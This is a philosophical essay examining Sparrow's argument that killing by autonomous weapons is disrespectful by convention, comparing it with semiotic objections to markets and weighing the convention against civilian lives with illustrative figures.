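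Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes the drone maker Kokhanovskyi on the ten-drone Ukrainian test: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Someone might talk about exterminating pests in the same way, though it would be unfair to conclude much from one remark.

The resemblance has limits, though. Treating people as vermin would be demeaning mostly because it assumes that their lives don't matter, and that assumption has little to do with traps. A farmer who carefully shoots rats one at a time respects them no more than one who lays poison. Soldiers can also surrender, and the enemy must then spare them. An army whose AWS reliably stopped attacking people who surrendered would be treating them in a way that nobody treats rats. Artillery and mines also kill whoever happens to be there. The comparison explains why someone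 might see killing by robot as degrading, but the third step requires that people generally do see it that way.

### Whether there is such a convention

Sparrow relies on a 2013 survey that found high levels of hostility among Americans to letting robots kill people. He thinks the most plausible interpretation is that most people already feel strongly that such killing would express profound disrespect for the value of human life.

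However, people might oppose autonomous weapons for many reasons. They might expect the machines to malfunction, or not want to widen the gap between countries with advanced weapons and those without. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) adds that someone who opposes all weapons would oppose these even if they weren't autonomous. A later survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, treats concern about indignity as separate from concerns about accidents and responsibility.

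Even a survey that isolates moral opposition may not provide the evidence Sparrow needs, which is that people think autonomous weapons insult those they kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which covers nine countries, asks people whether they agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Someone could agree with all three statements without ever having thought of the weapons as insulting.

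Even if a survey showed that most people think killing by robot is disrespectful, they might only share a moral belief, which is different from a convention. Refusing a handshake is an insult in a society where everyone takes it as one, but left-handed people don't become untrustworthy because everyone believes they are. People who object to killer robots probably don't think they are describing a custom like shaking hands. They think the practice itself is wrong, and in that case we need to know why.

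Sparrow gives a partial answer in *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016). He treats public outrage as one indicator that something is wrong with the relation between the person who kills and the person killed. But evidence that a killing is wrong doesn't explain why it is wrong. If outrage is only evidence of a defect in the relation, Sparrow has returned to his first argument and has to say what the defect is. If the shared reaction itself makes the killing disrespectful, he has to show that the reaction works like the convention of shaking hands.

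It is also unclear which weapons the convention would cover. In the same interview, Sparrow mentions that people were uncomfortable when police killed someone with an explosive charge on a bomb-disposal robot shortly before. He thinks this reaction may be significant, though he acknowledges that the robot was not autonomous. If people object to robots killing anyone, they also object to some remotely controlled weapons, so the pilot in the matched case should not be operating remotely from a console.

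Other weapons that select their own targets may not trouble people much. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow discusses modern anti-tank mines that can distinguish an armoured vehicle from a tractor. He says that such a mine in a sense chooses its target, but that it is hard to get too worried about it. This may be partly because the mine is designed to attack vehicles. But the public reaction may depend less on whether a machine selects the target than on how much the weapon resembles a robot from a film. A convention can bind people even if its boundaries are unclear, but a treaty needs clearer ones.

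### Mutilating the dead

Sparrow's main support for the argument is the rule against mutilating enemy corpses. Mutilation is a war crime even though the dead can't suffer. Sparrow thinks it is wrong because, and to the extent that, it expresses a profound disrespect for the dead and their humanity. What counts as mutilation varies between societies. Burning a body might be desecration in one and a proper funeral in another. But he thinks the duty to treat the enemy's dead with respect is deeper than these conventions and much less open to revision.

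Most people would say that a soldier who mutilates a body and then sinks it at sea has done something wrong, even if nobody ever finds out. The grief that mutilation causes families and the revenge it invites therefore don't seem to fully explain the rule against it. The example gives good support to the idea that what we express towards an enemy can matter in itself, and that convention can settle the details of a serious duty.

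It is less clear that using an autonomous weapon resembles mutilation. Soldiers who cut off ears as trophies usually mean to insult the dead, whereas a commander may choose an autonomous weapon because it is accurate. A closer comparison would be soldiers under fire who stack enemy bodies into a wall for cover. They need the cover and don't mean to insult anyone, but many people would still be uneasy about their using bodies this way. So an act can seem to desecrate the dead even if the people doing it mean no insult.

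A pathologist who cuts open the bodies of enemy soldiers to identify them for their families may do more damage than the trophy hunters, but few people would call it desecration, because under the shared understanding her purpose matters. An army that uses AWS because they are cheaper than pilots may be more like the soldiers behind the wall, while a commander who sends one because it is the weapon most likely to spare the family next door may be more like the pathologist. Hostility to the general idea of robots killing people doesn't show whether the convention, if there is one, includes an exception for that commander.

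The two rules also differ in cost. Soldiers can nearly always leave corpses alone without anyone dying as a result.

### What a shared convention would make the act express

In the Ethics & International Affairs interview, Sparrow asks what attitude towards the enemy we express by sending robots to kill them. If people share a convention that being killed by a robot is degrading, a commander who knows this and uses an AWS for no particular reason gives some evidence of contempt. The convention would also let an army use robots to send a deliberate message, just as other conventions let people insult each other with gestures. But neither point applies to a commander who uses an AWS in secret and only to protect a school.

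The argument therefore works best as a claim about how people are treated. Her strike gets its meaning from a public convention, even if the strike itself is secret. The example of the corpse sunk at sea supports this reading, because that act is also wrong even if nobody sees it. The argument's weak point is still whether people share the convention at all.

### Opinion without a good reason behind it

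Jenkins and Purves accept that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it. But they point out that only some of the things that sway public opinion have anything to do with moral truth. They conclude that ethicists should not let opinion decide the matter, especially when there is no robust moral distinction between AWS and the weapons armies already use. They have since looked for such a distinction with Michael Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, which explores the roots of the objections. The paper begins from the fact that many people find killing by AWS grotesque, but critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter morally.

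Jenkins and Purves's point defeats any argument that infers that these weapons are wrong simply because most people oppose them. It has less force against a real convention of respect, because such conventions often have no deeper reason behind them. No moral truth makes the right hand the proper one to shake, but someone who knowingly offers the left may still be rude. So Jenkins and Purves are right that we should ask for people's reasons if they merely disapprove of AWS, but Sparrow's argument survives the objection if the disapproval reflects a shared convention.

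### Two requests to an enemy

A critic who replied to Sparrow in 2022 uses two invented cases to test the demand for sound reasons. In one, a nation at war asks its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent against it. Its traditions hold that only people of its own race are worthy opponents, so its people would find being killed by anyone else deeply disrespectful. The critic thinks this request should carry no weight.

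In the other case, a nation believes that copper is impure and contaminates the soul, so it asks its enemy not to use ammunition that contains it. If copper-free ammunition is available and works equally well, the critic thinks the enemy has at least some moral reason to use it, even if the belief is a superstition. So a convention can deserve some respect without resting on sound moral reasoning.

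The two cases are persuasive, but bad reasoning is not the only thing wrong with the racial request. An army that agreed to it would demean its black soldiers by telling them they were unfit to fight, whereas giving up AWS demeans nobody. In that respect the convention against killing by robot is closer to the request about copper, and the critic agrees that the convention gives armies a reason not to use AWS.

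The strength of this reason depends on the kind of respect involved. The critic distinguishes basic respect for persons, which Kantian philosophers treat as the foundation of many or all duties, from the symbolic respect we show by following conventions. Symbolic respect may rest on basic respect, but so do weightier duties, such as the duty to prevent deaths. In a society where touching a stranger with your left hand is rude, you have a reason not to do it. That reason disappears if a stranger is trapped in a burning car and you need both hands to pull her out. Likewise, the request about copper gives no reason to avoid it if using copper would end the war sooner and with much less suffering.

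The critic concludes that the convention against AWS gives a real but fairly weak reason not to use them, which doesn't obviously outweigh saving lives or defending oneself against an unjust attack. The critic grants for the sake of argument that public revulsion is widespread, so this conclusion doesn't depend on doubting the surveys.

### Respect for whom

The critic mostly takes Sparrow to be concerned with respect for the people who hold the convention. On this reading, whoever uses AWS tells members of the public that their feelings don't matter. The critic also says at one point that following a convention can show respect for the individuals whom an action affects.

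Sparrow refers repeatedly to respect for the humanity of our enemies, and says that using AWS would disrespect "the humanity of those they are tasked to kill". In his argument, the person wronged is the target, and the public matters because its shared understanding determines what killing someone this way means.

The copper case obscures the difference, because the people who would be shot also hold the belief. Suppose one of the soldiers is a foreign volunteer who thinks the belief is nonsense. Shooting him with copper might slight the nation he is fighting for, but it is hard to see how it slights him. Now suppose he never cared what would happen to his body, and the enemy mutilates it. Many people would say this does wrong him. If Sparrow is right that AWS are like mutilation, they degrade even a soldier who doesn't mind being killed by a robot.

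This raises the question of whose convention counts. Sparrow's evidence is a survey of Americans, but the people an American AWS would kill would mostly belong to other societies. If both sides regard killing by robot as degrading, it doesn't matter whose convention counts. If only the attackers do, they are at least doing something they themselves consider contemptuous. If only the targets do, the attackers can plead ignorance, as the nation in the copper case does, until somebody tells them.

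The critic's reading also affects how much the convention matters. Ignoring public feeling is a fairly minor wrong, which saving lives plausibly outweighs. Treating a person's life as worthless is more serious, even if a convention determines what counts as doing so. An army may not mutilate corpses even if this would frighten the enemy into surrendering a week earlier. So conventions of respect are not always weak, and the critic doesn't claim they are.

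The critic hasn't shown that using an AWS is closer to touching someone with the wrong hand than to mutilation, and Sparrow hasn't shown the opposite. In the matched case this hardly matters, because nobody's life depends on the choice and even a weak reason is enough to prefer the pilot. It matters a great deal to the third civilian, who will die if the army sends soldiers instead of more accurate machines. The convention would justify sending soldiers only if it were strong enough to outweigh his life.

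### Making a weapon evil by treaty

Sparrow concludes that states should recognise AWS as evil in themselves and ban them. In the Ethics & International Affairs interview, he gives poison gas, fragmenting bullets and rape as traditional examples of such means of war. Some opponents of a ban say it is too early to judge robot weapons because nobody has seen enough of them in action. Sparrow replies that this objection has little force because the wrong lies in using the weapons, not in their effects. His reply is good if the convention already exists, but seeing the weapons in use could change what people think it means to use them.

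He admits that giving a weapon this status by treaty is intellectually unsettling, because something evil in itself should be so whatever the law says. He answers that people have always disagreed about which weapons are evil in themselves. People once widely accepted chemical weapons as a legitimate means of war, and came to regard them as evil only after a period of argument. If the campaign against AWS succeeds, he expects people to say that the ban recognised something that was already true.

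By "convention" Sparrow means a shared social understanding, not a formal rule, so a treaty could record a convention without creating it, as the law against mutilation does. Gas is an imperfect precedent, however, because it burns people's lungs regardless of convention.

Some campaigners' statements suggest that the shared understanding is not yet settled. Sparrow says in the interview that "we are at a decision point" and should try to solidify certain social understandings now. He helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns on these weapons. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* describes nearly universal repugnance as a possible "engine" for a movement against killer robots, but proposes human control as a new principle that need not follow from existing law or philosophy. Campaigners may reasonably try to strengthen a convention,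 but they can't defend doing so by saying that killing by robot is already disrespectful if it will become clearly disrespectful only once they succeed.

The convention could also disappear. Sparrow concedes in a note that if the campaign fails, revulsion may fade as AWS become a familiar part of war, as it did with artillery and submarines. His argument would then no longer hold. He thinks familiarity could also have the opposite effect, because people who live among robots may want to keep a firm distinction between "us" and "them".

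Manners can change in this way. If enough managers sack people by text, employees may stop taking it as an insult. It is much stranger to say the same of a grave wrong, because an army could then make its conduct acceptable simply by carrying on until everyone got used to it. Slavery did not become respectful in societies that were used to it. Sparrow can reply that the duty to respect our enemies remains while its content changes, as with the treatment of corpses. But then contempt is what is evil in itself, and using AWS is only one way of showing it, for as long as people understand it that way.

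Sparrow accepts that the case against AWS depends on convention and is therefore much weaker than critics might like, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify working towards a treaty. In the Jacobin interview ten years later, he warns that machines will make more and more decisions about targets "unless people band together to stop it". If what people do now will affect whether killing by robot counts as disrespectful in future, they need a reason to keep the convention other than that they already have it.

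## Symbolic objections to markets, and whether their failure carries over to weapons

If killing by robot is disrespectful only because people see it that way, they could perhaps learn to see it differently, and some civilians might live as a result. Philosophers have debated a similar suggestion about markets. Many people find selling a kidney degrading even if the sale harms nobody. Their critics reply that we should stop seeing such sales as degrading, because more patients would then get the kidneys they need.

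### Objections to selling kidneys, sex and votes

A semiotic objection to selling something is that a market in it expresses the wrong attitude, whether or not it harms or exploits anyone. The political philosopher Michael Sandel thinks that auctioning children for adoption would express the wrong way of valuing them, even if the buyers treated the children well. He also objects to bets on the deaths of strangers because they express a dehumanizing attitude.

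In *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski distinguish three objections of this kind. Kidneys, sex and votes can serve as examples:

- The "mere commodity" objection is that buying something shows you regard it as merely useful. Someone who buys a kidney might seem to regard the human body as a source of spare parts.
- The "wrong signal" objection is that buying something communicates disrespect, whatever the buyer's own attitude. A man who pays a woman for sex may like and respect her, but on this view the payment still demeans her.
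- The "wrong currency" objection is that money communicates distance, which is out of place in some relationships. Offering a fellow citizen cash for her vote turns a relationship between equals who govern together into a business deal.

The wrong signal objection is the closest to Sparrow's argument from convention, since neither depends on what the person acting feels.

Jonker (2026) explains in *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets* why such objections appeal to philosophers. They seem to identify something wrong with the market itself, so nobody has to investigate its effects, and only a ban would fix the problem. In-principle objections to AWS have the same appeal, since better sensors would not answer them.

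### Brennan and Jaworski's answer

Brennan and Jaworski argue that market exchange has no fixed meaning. In some cultures people see nothing wrong with giving money as a gift, though Sandel thinks it shows less thought than a traditional present. Among the Merina of Madagascar, a husband shows respect for his wife by giving her money after sex, and not doing so is disrespectful. *The Ethical Significance of Symbolic Meanings* (2015), a commentary on their paper, repeats several more of their examples. Families in Romania, China and Victorian England hired mourners to honour their dead. Daniel Reeves and Bethany Soule, the couple who created the app Beeminder, pay each other for jobs such as putting the children to bed, and say this has made them happier and less resentful.

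If people could give a practice a different meaning, we can ask whether they should. Brennan and Jaworski think we should judge a "code of meaning" by its consequences. A code of meaning is a society's understanding of what expresses what. People once thought that anaesthesia showed contempt for God's will and that life insurance showed a wish to profit from death. If they had kept thinking so, patients would have suffered needlessly and orphans would have had to rely on charity. Brennan and Jaworski also imagine a law of physics that makes an infant die whenever anybody says "I respect you as an end in yourself!" We would have to stop saying it, even though it expresses respect.

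They then apply this to organs such as kidneys. The law sets the price of an organ at zero, and people donate far fewer than patients need. Suppose a well-regulated market would prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths a year without exploiting anyone. Brennan and Jaworski say that if people in Western cultures still see the sales as disrespectful, the fault is in the culture, and people should change what they count as disrespect.

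Once people have changed the code, trading no longer expresses disrespect, so Brennan and Jaworski don't need to argue that saving lives outweighs the disrespect. If changing the code is impossible or too difficult, they think individuals may trade anyway and will be "justified, not merely excused" in expressing disrespect. The argument applies only if there is no other serious objection to the market, such as that it violates rights or harms third parties.

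Some of Brennan and Jaworski's best evidence concerns funeral customs rather than markets. An extract from their later book, in *Anthropology Versus Commodification*, retells a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks whether they would eat their dead fathers. They refused, because they honoured the dead by burning them. He then asked the Callatians, who did eat their dead fathers, whether they would burn them instead, and they refused too. Brennan and Jaworski infer that both peoples accepted a duty to show respect for the dead but spoke "different (ritualistic) languages". Asking which custom is correct is a bit like asking whether English or French is the correct language.

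The story supports Brennan and Jaworski's claim that signs of respect vary. But in Herodotus's version, Darius asks how much money the Greeks would take to eat their fathers, and they say no sum would persuade them. Herodotus tells the story to show how firmly people hold their own customs. Brennan and Jaworski therefore need another argument to show that people should ever give up such a custom for a benefit.

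Brennan and Jaworski give the example of the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who ate their dead relatives as a mark of respect and caught a deadly disease from the infected brains. They say the Fore had strong moral reasons to change how they showed respect. This is convincing, but the Fore still had a duty to honour their dead and only needed a different way to do it. Sparrow says much the same about corpses, so he agrees with Brennan and Jaworski on this point.

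### Meanings that nobody can change

Several philosophers have replied that at least some of what a market means doesn't depend on culture. Jonker's 2019 paper on markets discusses three of them.

Anthony Booth's reply is about goods that have no common measure, such as sex and money. Someone who accepts a market price for sex accepts that the market may compare the two, and Booth thinks the sale communicates this in any culture. A seller who doesn't believe that sex and money are comparable therefore communicates something that conflicts with her beliefs. A whole community that permits the market can do the same. Booth thinks this is wrong because the community signals that it is something it has chosen not to be.

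Jacob Sparks argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that buying something always expresses a preference for it, so buying certain goods expresses an inappropriate attitude towards closely related goods that money can't buy. For example, a man who hires a companion for the evening might express a preference for company on demand over friendship. In *Come On, Come On, Love Me for the Money* (2018), Brennan and Jaworski answer that someone can make such a purchase without having a defective preference. The man may hire a companion because he has no friends in town. They also answer that Sparks hasn't shown that acting on a defective preference is wrong.

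Mark Wells thinks that when people charge for something they already have a duty to do, such as saving a drowning child, they necessarily communicate the wrong motive.

Jonker thinks all three confuse what a market indicates, as smoke indicates fire, with what it expresses by convention. Separating the two creates a dilemma. If a sale indicates a bad attitude, people can't change that by agreement, but then the real objection is to the attitude. If the sale expresses the attitude only by convention, people can change the convention, and the question is whether the benefits of changing it would outweigh the drawbacks. Jonker calls this second step the "collapsing move", because what seemed to be an objection to the market itself collapses into that question.

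Here is how the dilemma applies to each reply:

| Reply | If the sale indicates something | If the sale expresses something by convention |
|---|---|---|
| Booth | It indicates only that the seller accepts these terms. She may still think sex has no price. | It may express that she endorses the comparison, but people could stop taking it that way. |
| Sparks | It is evidence of a preference, so the objection is to the preference. | It may commit the buyer to further choices, but we can decide to care about what she actually thinks. |
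| Wells | It shows a rescuer who is doing something wrong, so the objection is to what he does. | People could stop reading the fee as a sign of his motive. |

Jonker is most convincing about Wells. A child whose rescuer demands payment has a complaint about the demand without needing a theory of what it means. Jonker's answer to Booth works better for an individual seller than for a government. A woman who sells sex may just be taking the best option she has, but a legislature that sets up a market in sex has usually decided that such a market is acceptable. Even then, the objection would be to that decision.

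Other defenders accept that meanings can change but focus on the effects of the meanings that exist now. David Dick's *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* (2018) argues that critics of markets usually object to messages that cause or constitute some further wrong. If selling sex conveys that women are inferior, for example, women may suffer discrimination as a result. Barry Maguire and Brookes Brown argue in *Markets, Interpersonal Practices, and Signal Distortion* (2019) that markets can make it harder for people to show what they feel. If a rich man's daughter pays people to attend his funeral, nobody can tell which of them came out of grief.

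Something similar could happen in war. If a soldier spares an enemy, the enemy may learn that somebody took pity on him, but if an AWS holds its fire, he learns only that he didn't fit the target profile. If armies stopped sending soldiers, they would lose one way of showing mercy to each other, and this might make peace harder to reach. That concern is reasonable, but it is about outcomes and would need evidence to support it.

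### The meaning of the good

In *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended* (2021), the philosopher David Rondel says Brennan and Jaworski have concentrated on the wrong meaning, because semiotic objections depend on the meaning of the goods for sale, not the meaning of markets. On his view, we should first ask how people ought to value a kidney or a friendship, and then whether market norms allow them to value it that way. As Elizabeth Anderson describes these norms, buyers and sellers are usually strangers, each may pursue their own advantage, and their reasons for wanting something are irrelevant to the exchange.

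Rondel compares markets with lotteries. Suppose someone proposed distributing everything by lottery, including sexual partners, and answered critics by saying that the meaning of lotteries is a social construct. That reply would be true, but it wouldn't answer the objection that a lottery is the wrong way to find a partner.

He also argues that selling a good can change it. A Nobel Prize that anyone could buy would no longer be the same honour. Likewise, what a Merina husband and wife exchange may not be the good Westerners call respectful sex, so the example doesn't show that one good has different meanings in different places. If a market replaces a good with something else, we can't say it supplies the original good more efficiently.

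The lottery example does show that contingency alone proves very little. But Rondel's claim that there is a proper way to value a good needs its own defence, and once it has one, the objection no longer depends on what the sale expresses. Selling a good also does not always change what matters about it. A patient with a bought kidney is as healthy as one with a donated kidney, and a civilian's survival is no less valuable because it resulted from an AWS's greater accuracy.

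Applying Rondel's approach to weapons would mean asking what kind of decision it is to kill someone, and whether a machine's way of selecting people suits it. The dignity arguments were attempts to answer that question. An impersonal procedure isn't always an insult, even when lives are at stake. In 1969 the United States began choosing conscripts for Vietnam by lottery, partly because many people thought the judgement of local draft boards was unfair. The lottery determined who would face danger, not who would die, but it suggests that taking a decision away from human judgement can be a way of treating people as equals.

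Rondel says that critics of markets mostly object to "pervasive" markets, in which laws and institutions make buying and selling the normal way to distribute something. They can still allow an "incidental" sale in an emergency. If terrorists would bomb a city unless a willing woman sold them her services as a surrogate mother, we could permit the sale and still think surrogacy shouldn't be a business. A critic of autonomous weapons could similarly let a commander use one to stop a massacre and still oppose making them a normal part of war.

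He also notices that Brennan and Jaworski's test could support restrictions. If we should drop a taboo that does more harm than good, we should presumably also adopt one whose benefits outweigh its harms. The test might therefore support Sparrow, who wants states to strengthen the convention against killing by robot.

### Jonker's own conclusion

Jonker rejects these defences of semiotic objections but doesn't conclude that everything should be for sale. In 2019 he argued that the critics' concerns remain plausible as objections to what markets cause or reveal. The philosopher Debra Satz says that prostitution represents women as the sexual servants of men. Jonker answers that it often makes them servants, which is a more serious problem. An objection can therefore become stronger when it no longer depends on what a market means.

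His 2026 paper adds a third way for an act to express an attitude, which he calls performance. An act performs an attitude if doing it commits you to having that attitude. Someone who apologises without remorse has still apologised, and we can hold the lack of remorse against him. People could change the words they use for apologising, but an apology would still commit the speaker to remorse.

Jonker thinks markets necessarily involve performances, because buyers and sellers make promises and claim property. He sees nothing wrong with these performances in themselves, and if anything, strangers who make binding promises to each other show a kind of mutual recognition. In his view, a market becomes objectionable when its commitments interfere with other practices, such as mourning or marriage, and whether it does so is an empirical question. He wants people who use expressive arguments against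 markets to defend their empirical assumptions, though he says he hasn't aimed "to bury" such arguments. He leaves open whether expressive arguments work better against discrimination.

War has performances too, such as surrender. A soldier who raises a white flag commits himself to stop fighting, and his enemy accepts a commitment to spare him. Launching a missile doesn't seem to commit anyone to an attitude. Nobody would call a strike insincere because the commander secretly admired the men it killed. So critics of AWS can't draw much on performance to object to the strike itself. They may be able to use it to explain why surrender matters, since a machine can stop firing at a man with a white flag but presumably can't make him a promise. But an army could make the promise in advance on the machine's behalf, provided the machine reliably spared those who surrendered.

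### The same argument about weapons

No published author seems to have applied Brennan and Jaworski's argument to AWS. The closest application is Danaher (2017), *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, which uses their work to argue that people could change what sex robots represent. Danaher had earlier suggested, on symbolic grounds, that there might be reason to outlaw some of them. Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, connect the two debates, but only by using the campaign against killer robots to assess the campaign against sex robots. The paper that compared the convention against AWS with a superstition about copper argues that saving lives can outweigh the convention, not that people should revise it.

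The following version is therefore a reconstruction, and Brennan and Jaworski have not endorsed it:

1. Killing by machine is disrespectful only because of a convention, and people could have a different one.
2. Following this convention will sometimes cost civilian lives, because an AWS would sometimes kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.
3. Apart from what it expresses, there is no serious objection to using an AWS in those situations.
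4. If a convention about what counts as disrespect costs lives, and there is no other serious objection to breaking it, people should change it. Until they do, individuals may break it to save those lives.
5. So people should stop treating killing by machine as disrespectful, and until they do, commanders may use AWS where that would save civilians.

Sparrow nearly grants the first premise, since he calls the account of respect behind his second argument "essentially conventional". The second premise is a version of Arkin's prediction. The third is much harder to defend because it assumes that engineers and lawmakers have dealt with every problem of reliability, accountability and escalation, and that the dignity objection fails. Someone who believes people have a right to a human decision about their death will reject the third premise immediately.

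The argument therefore works only against someone whose remaining objection is symbolic. Even then, it gives no reason to change the convention in the matched case, where the AWS saves nobody.

### Differences between a sale and a strike

Buyers and sellers agree to their deal. If a couple decide that paying each other for chores isn't insulting, outsiders are in a poor position to correct them. But the person an AWS selects, whom the strike allegedly insults, has agreed to nothing. Even a volunteer who accepts that enemy soldiers may kill him hasn't necessarily accepted that a machine may select him.

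This difference matters, but it doesn't defeat the argument. People who bet on the deaths of strangers don't ask the strangers either, and Brennan and Jaworski still reject the semiotic objection to those bets. The man in the matched case hasn't agreed to let a pilot kill him, nor have civilians agreed to face extra danger for the sake of a convention. These civilians may be his neighbours or his children, so he might well prefer the weapon that is more likely to miss them. Nobody will ask him, but that possibility makes it doubtful that the convention serves the people it is meant to respect.

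A more troubling difference is that the army that wants to change the meaning is also doing the killing. Rondel begins his paper with Adam Smith's advice to be suspicious of any commercial law that dealers propose. Jonker mentions that activists in the 1980s took "queer", an insult others had used against them, and turned it into a word they used with pride. It would have been absurd for the people who had used the insult to announce that the word was now friendly and that nobody should mind it. An army that tells its enemies not to feel degraded by its robots is in a similar position.

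The army could still be right, because having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false. Patients who need kidneys also have an interest in changing what kidney sales mean. Governments without these weapons may have the opposite interest, since they gain if other countries are ashamed to use AWS. It would be better to ask people who don't know whether they will use the weapons or be targeted by them, or civilians who live where wars are likely.

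In one respect the case for change is stronger for weapons than for kidneys. Patients who die because a country bans kidney sales die of disease, but if an army refuses to use a more accurate weapon, its own strikes kill the additional civilians. Most people think it is harder to justify killing someone than failing to save them. A symbolic reason strong enough to justify banning kidney sales might therefore be too weak to justify rejecting the weapon.

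The benefit is much less certain for AWS, however. *The Ethical Significance of Symbolic Meanings* notes that Iran has tried a kidney market and apparently doesn't have the shortages that countries like the United States have. AWS have no comparable record of sparing civilians.

Danaher faced the same problem with sex robots. He thought it exceptionally difficult to predict their effects before anyone had developed them, so he proposed treating their development as a social experiment, with ethical standards like those for medical research. It is hard to see how armies could do this. Medical researchers generally need their subjects' consent, and neither enemy soldiers nor nearby civilians are likely to give it. Tests on a firing range could show how well a weapon recognises its targets, but not how commanders would use it in war.

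Civilians might also get the benefit without AWS. A pilot could choose every target while software with the same sensors blocked any strike likely to hit a civilian. If this worked as well as an AWS, following the convention would cause no extra deaths and there would be no need to change it. It might not work as well where communications fail or decisions must be very fast, so the argument for changing the convention is strongest there.

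The last difference is that respect may not be entirely conventional. Brennan and Jaworski themselves hold that the Greeks and the Callatians shared a duty that neither people had invented. If respect for the enemy is a duty of that kind, some of what it requires may also be independent of convention. If a commander would wrong enemy soldiers by letting a machine select them as targets, even if everyone in their society considered it an honour to die by robot, then her act is wrong for a reason that no change of convention can remove.

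Jonker discusses one kind of meaning that people can't change. A blackface performance represents black people in a demeaning way, and a show that didn't represent them would no longer be blackface. But a market would still be a market if nobody saw anything demeaning in it. Cutting ears off corpses as trophies is closer to blackface, while AWS seem more like markets in this respect. An army uses them to defeat the enemy, and they would work the same way if nobody found them insulting.

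So a fixed core of respect would have to lie in how an AWS treats people, not in what it represents. Jonker makes a similar point in a note on recognition, where he asks why we should take a "detour" through an act's meaning if the act treats someone as an inferior. If machine selection treats people as inferiors whatever anyone thinks of it, defenders of the expressive objection have a version of the dignity objection and should defend it as one. If it does so only by convention, people can change the convention.

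Critics have a reply when people can't change a convention quickly. The law sent black passengers to the back of the bus, and it would have been outrageous to tell them to interpret the seating differently. But the seating laws belonged to a system that denied black people votes, jobs and safety, and changing what the seats meant would have left that system in place. If killing by AWS is part of a similar system of contempt, critics should be able to identify the rest of it. If it isn't, changing the convention is a more reasonable suggestion.

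### A trade-off with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how strong the symbolic reason would have to be. An army plans 20 strikes, each against one enemy combatant. If people select the targets, the strikes will kill 10 civilians on average. If an AWS selects them, the average will be 10, 9 or 7, depending on how good the system is. Everything else is the same, including the military result.

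Let *w* be the weight of the symbolic reason against using the AWS, measured in civilian lives. If *w* is 2, for example, the army should accept up to two more civilian deaths to avoid expressing disrespect in these strikes. If the AWS would kill *A* civilians on average, people should select the targets when *w* is greater than 10 − *A*.

| Civilian deaths with the AWS | Lives the AWS would save | People should select the targets if *w* is |
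|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | more than 0 |
| 9 | 1 | more than 1 |
| 7 | 3 | more than 3 |

When the AWS and the human-selected strikes would each kill 10 civilians, any symbolic reason against using the AWS is enough, because nothing counts on the other side. But real choices are seldom so evenly balanced. Suppose the human-selected strikes need a crewed aircraft, and the pilot has a 2% chance of dying over the campaign. If the pilot's life counts the same as a civilian's, *w* has to be more than 0.02. This is still a low threshold, but a convention with no weight of its own wouldn't meet it.

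When the AWS would kill 9, a defender of the convention has to say that avoiding the insult is worth more than a civilian's life. If the convention is like a rule against touching strangers with the left hand, *w* is close to zero and the army should use the AWS. If it is more like the rule against mutilating corpses, *w* could be above 1 and perhaps above 3. Sparrow thinks the convention is strong enough to support a treaty, but he doesn't say how many lives it is worth, which his argument requires.

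It also matters whether insults add up. If each of the 20 combatants suffers a separate insult, *w* is 20 times the weight of one insult. To justify human selection when the AWS would kill 9 civilians, each insult would have to weigh more than one twentieth of a civilian life. When it would kill 7, each would have to weigh more than three twentieths. These thresholds seem less demanding than a whole life, but insults of that weight would also mean that an army killing thousands of combatants should accept hundreds of additional civilian deaths to keep human selection. Anderson and Pildes would reject this kind of sum, but someone who agrees with them still needs a way to decide which strikes the army should order.

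When the army is unsure how well an AWS will perform, a weaker symbolic reason can justify rejecting it. Suppose human soldiers would kill 10 civilians on average and the AWS killed an average of 7 in realistic trials, but there is a 40% chance that it will kill 13 in a real city. The expected number of deaths is then 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 13 = 9.4, so the AWS saves an average of 0.6 lives instead of 3. A symbolic reason worth one life, which was too weak before, is now enough to reject the AWS. If the chance of the bad result rises above 50%, the AWS can be expected to kill more civilians than soldiers would, and the army doesn't need a symbolic reason to reject it.

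These calculations treat the convention as fixed, as a commander must. Brennan and Jaworski would also ask whether society should keep it. If armies fought 100 such campaigns, AWS that killed 7 civilians in each would save 300 lives. Changing the convention would save those lives and, once people saw the weapons differently, also remove the insult. Until then, a commander who used an AWS would still insult the people it killed, though Brennan and Jaworski would presumably call her justified.

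The same method could favour keeping the convention. Suppose the convention makes leaders a little less willing to fight, and over the same period prevents one war that would have killed 500 civilians. Keeping it would then save more lives than changing it, even if AWS were better at sparing civilians in every campaign. This would be a good argument for the convention, but it depends on the convention's effects and would work just as well if nobody thought using AWS was insulting.

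Someone might instead refuse to put a number on the symbolic reason, and say that an army must never let a machine select people, even if the machine would kill none of the 10 civilians. That position is very hard to defend if the wrong comes only from a convention, because the civilians would die for something people could have agreed to see differently. To defend an absolute rule, critics of AWS need to identify a wrong that would remain even if everyone changed their minds about what killing by machine means.

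## What surveys show about public revulsion

Sparrow's argument from convention depends on three claims about public opinion: many people object to letting machines kill human beings, they would still object if the machine were no more likely than a person to make a mistake, and they object because they think such killing is disrespectful to the victim. If the second claim is false, they may only be worried about mistakes.

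### How many people object

Sparrow relied on a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. In May 2013 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about robotic weapons that could choose targets and fire without a human in the loop. Of these, 39% strongly opposed using the weapons and another 16% somewhat opposed it. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the margin of error as 3.6 percentage points. Some respondents read the campaigners' phrase "killer robots" and others read "fully autonomous weapons", but the wording made no significant difference to their answers.

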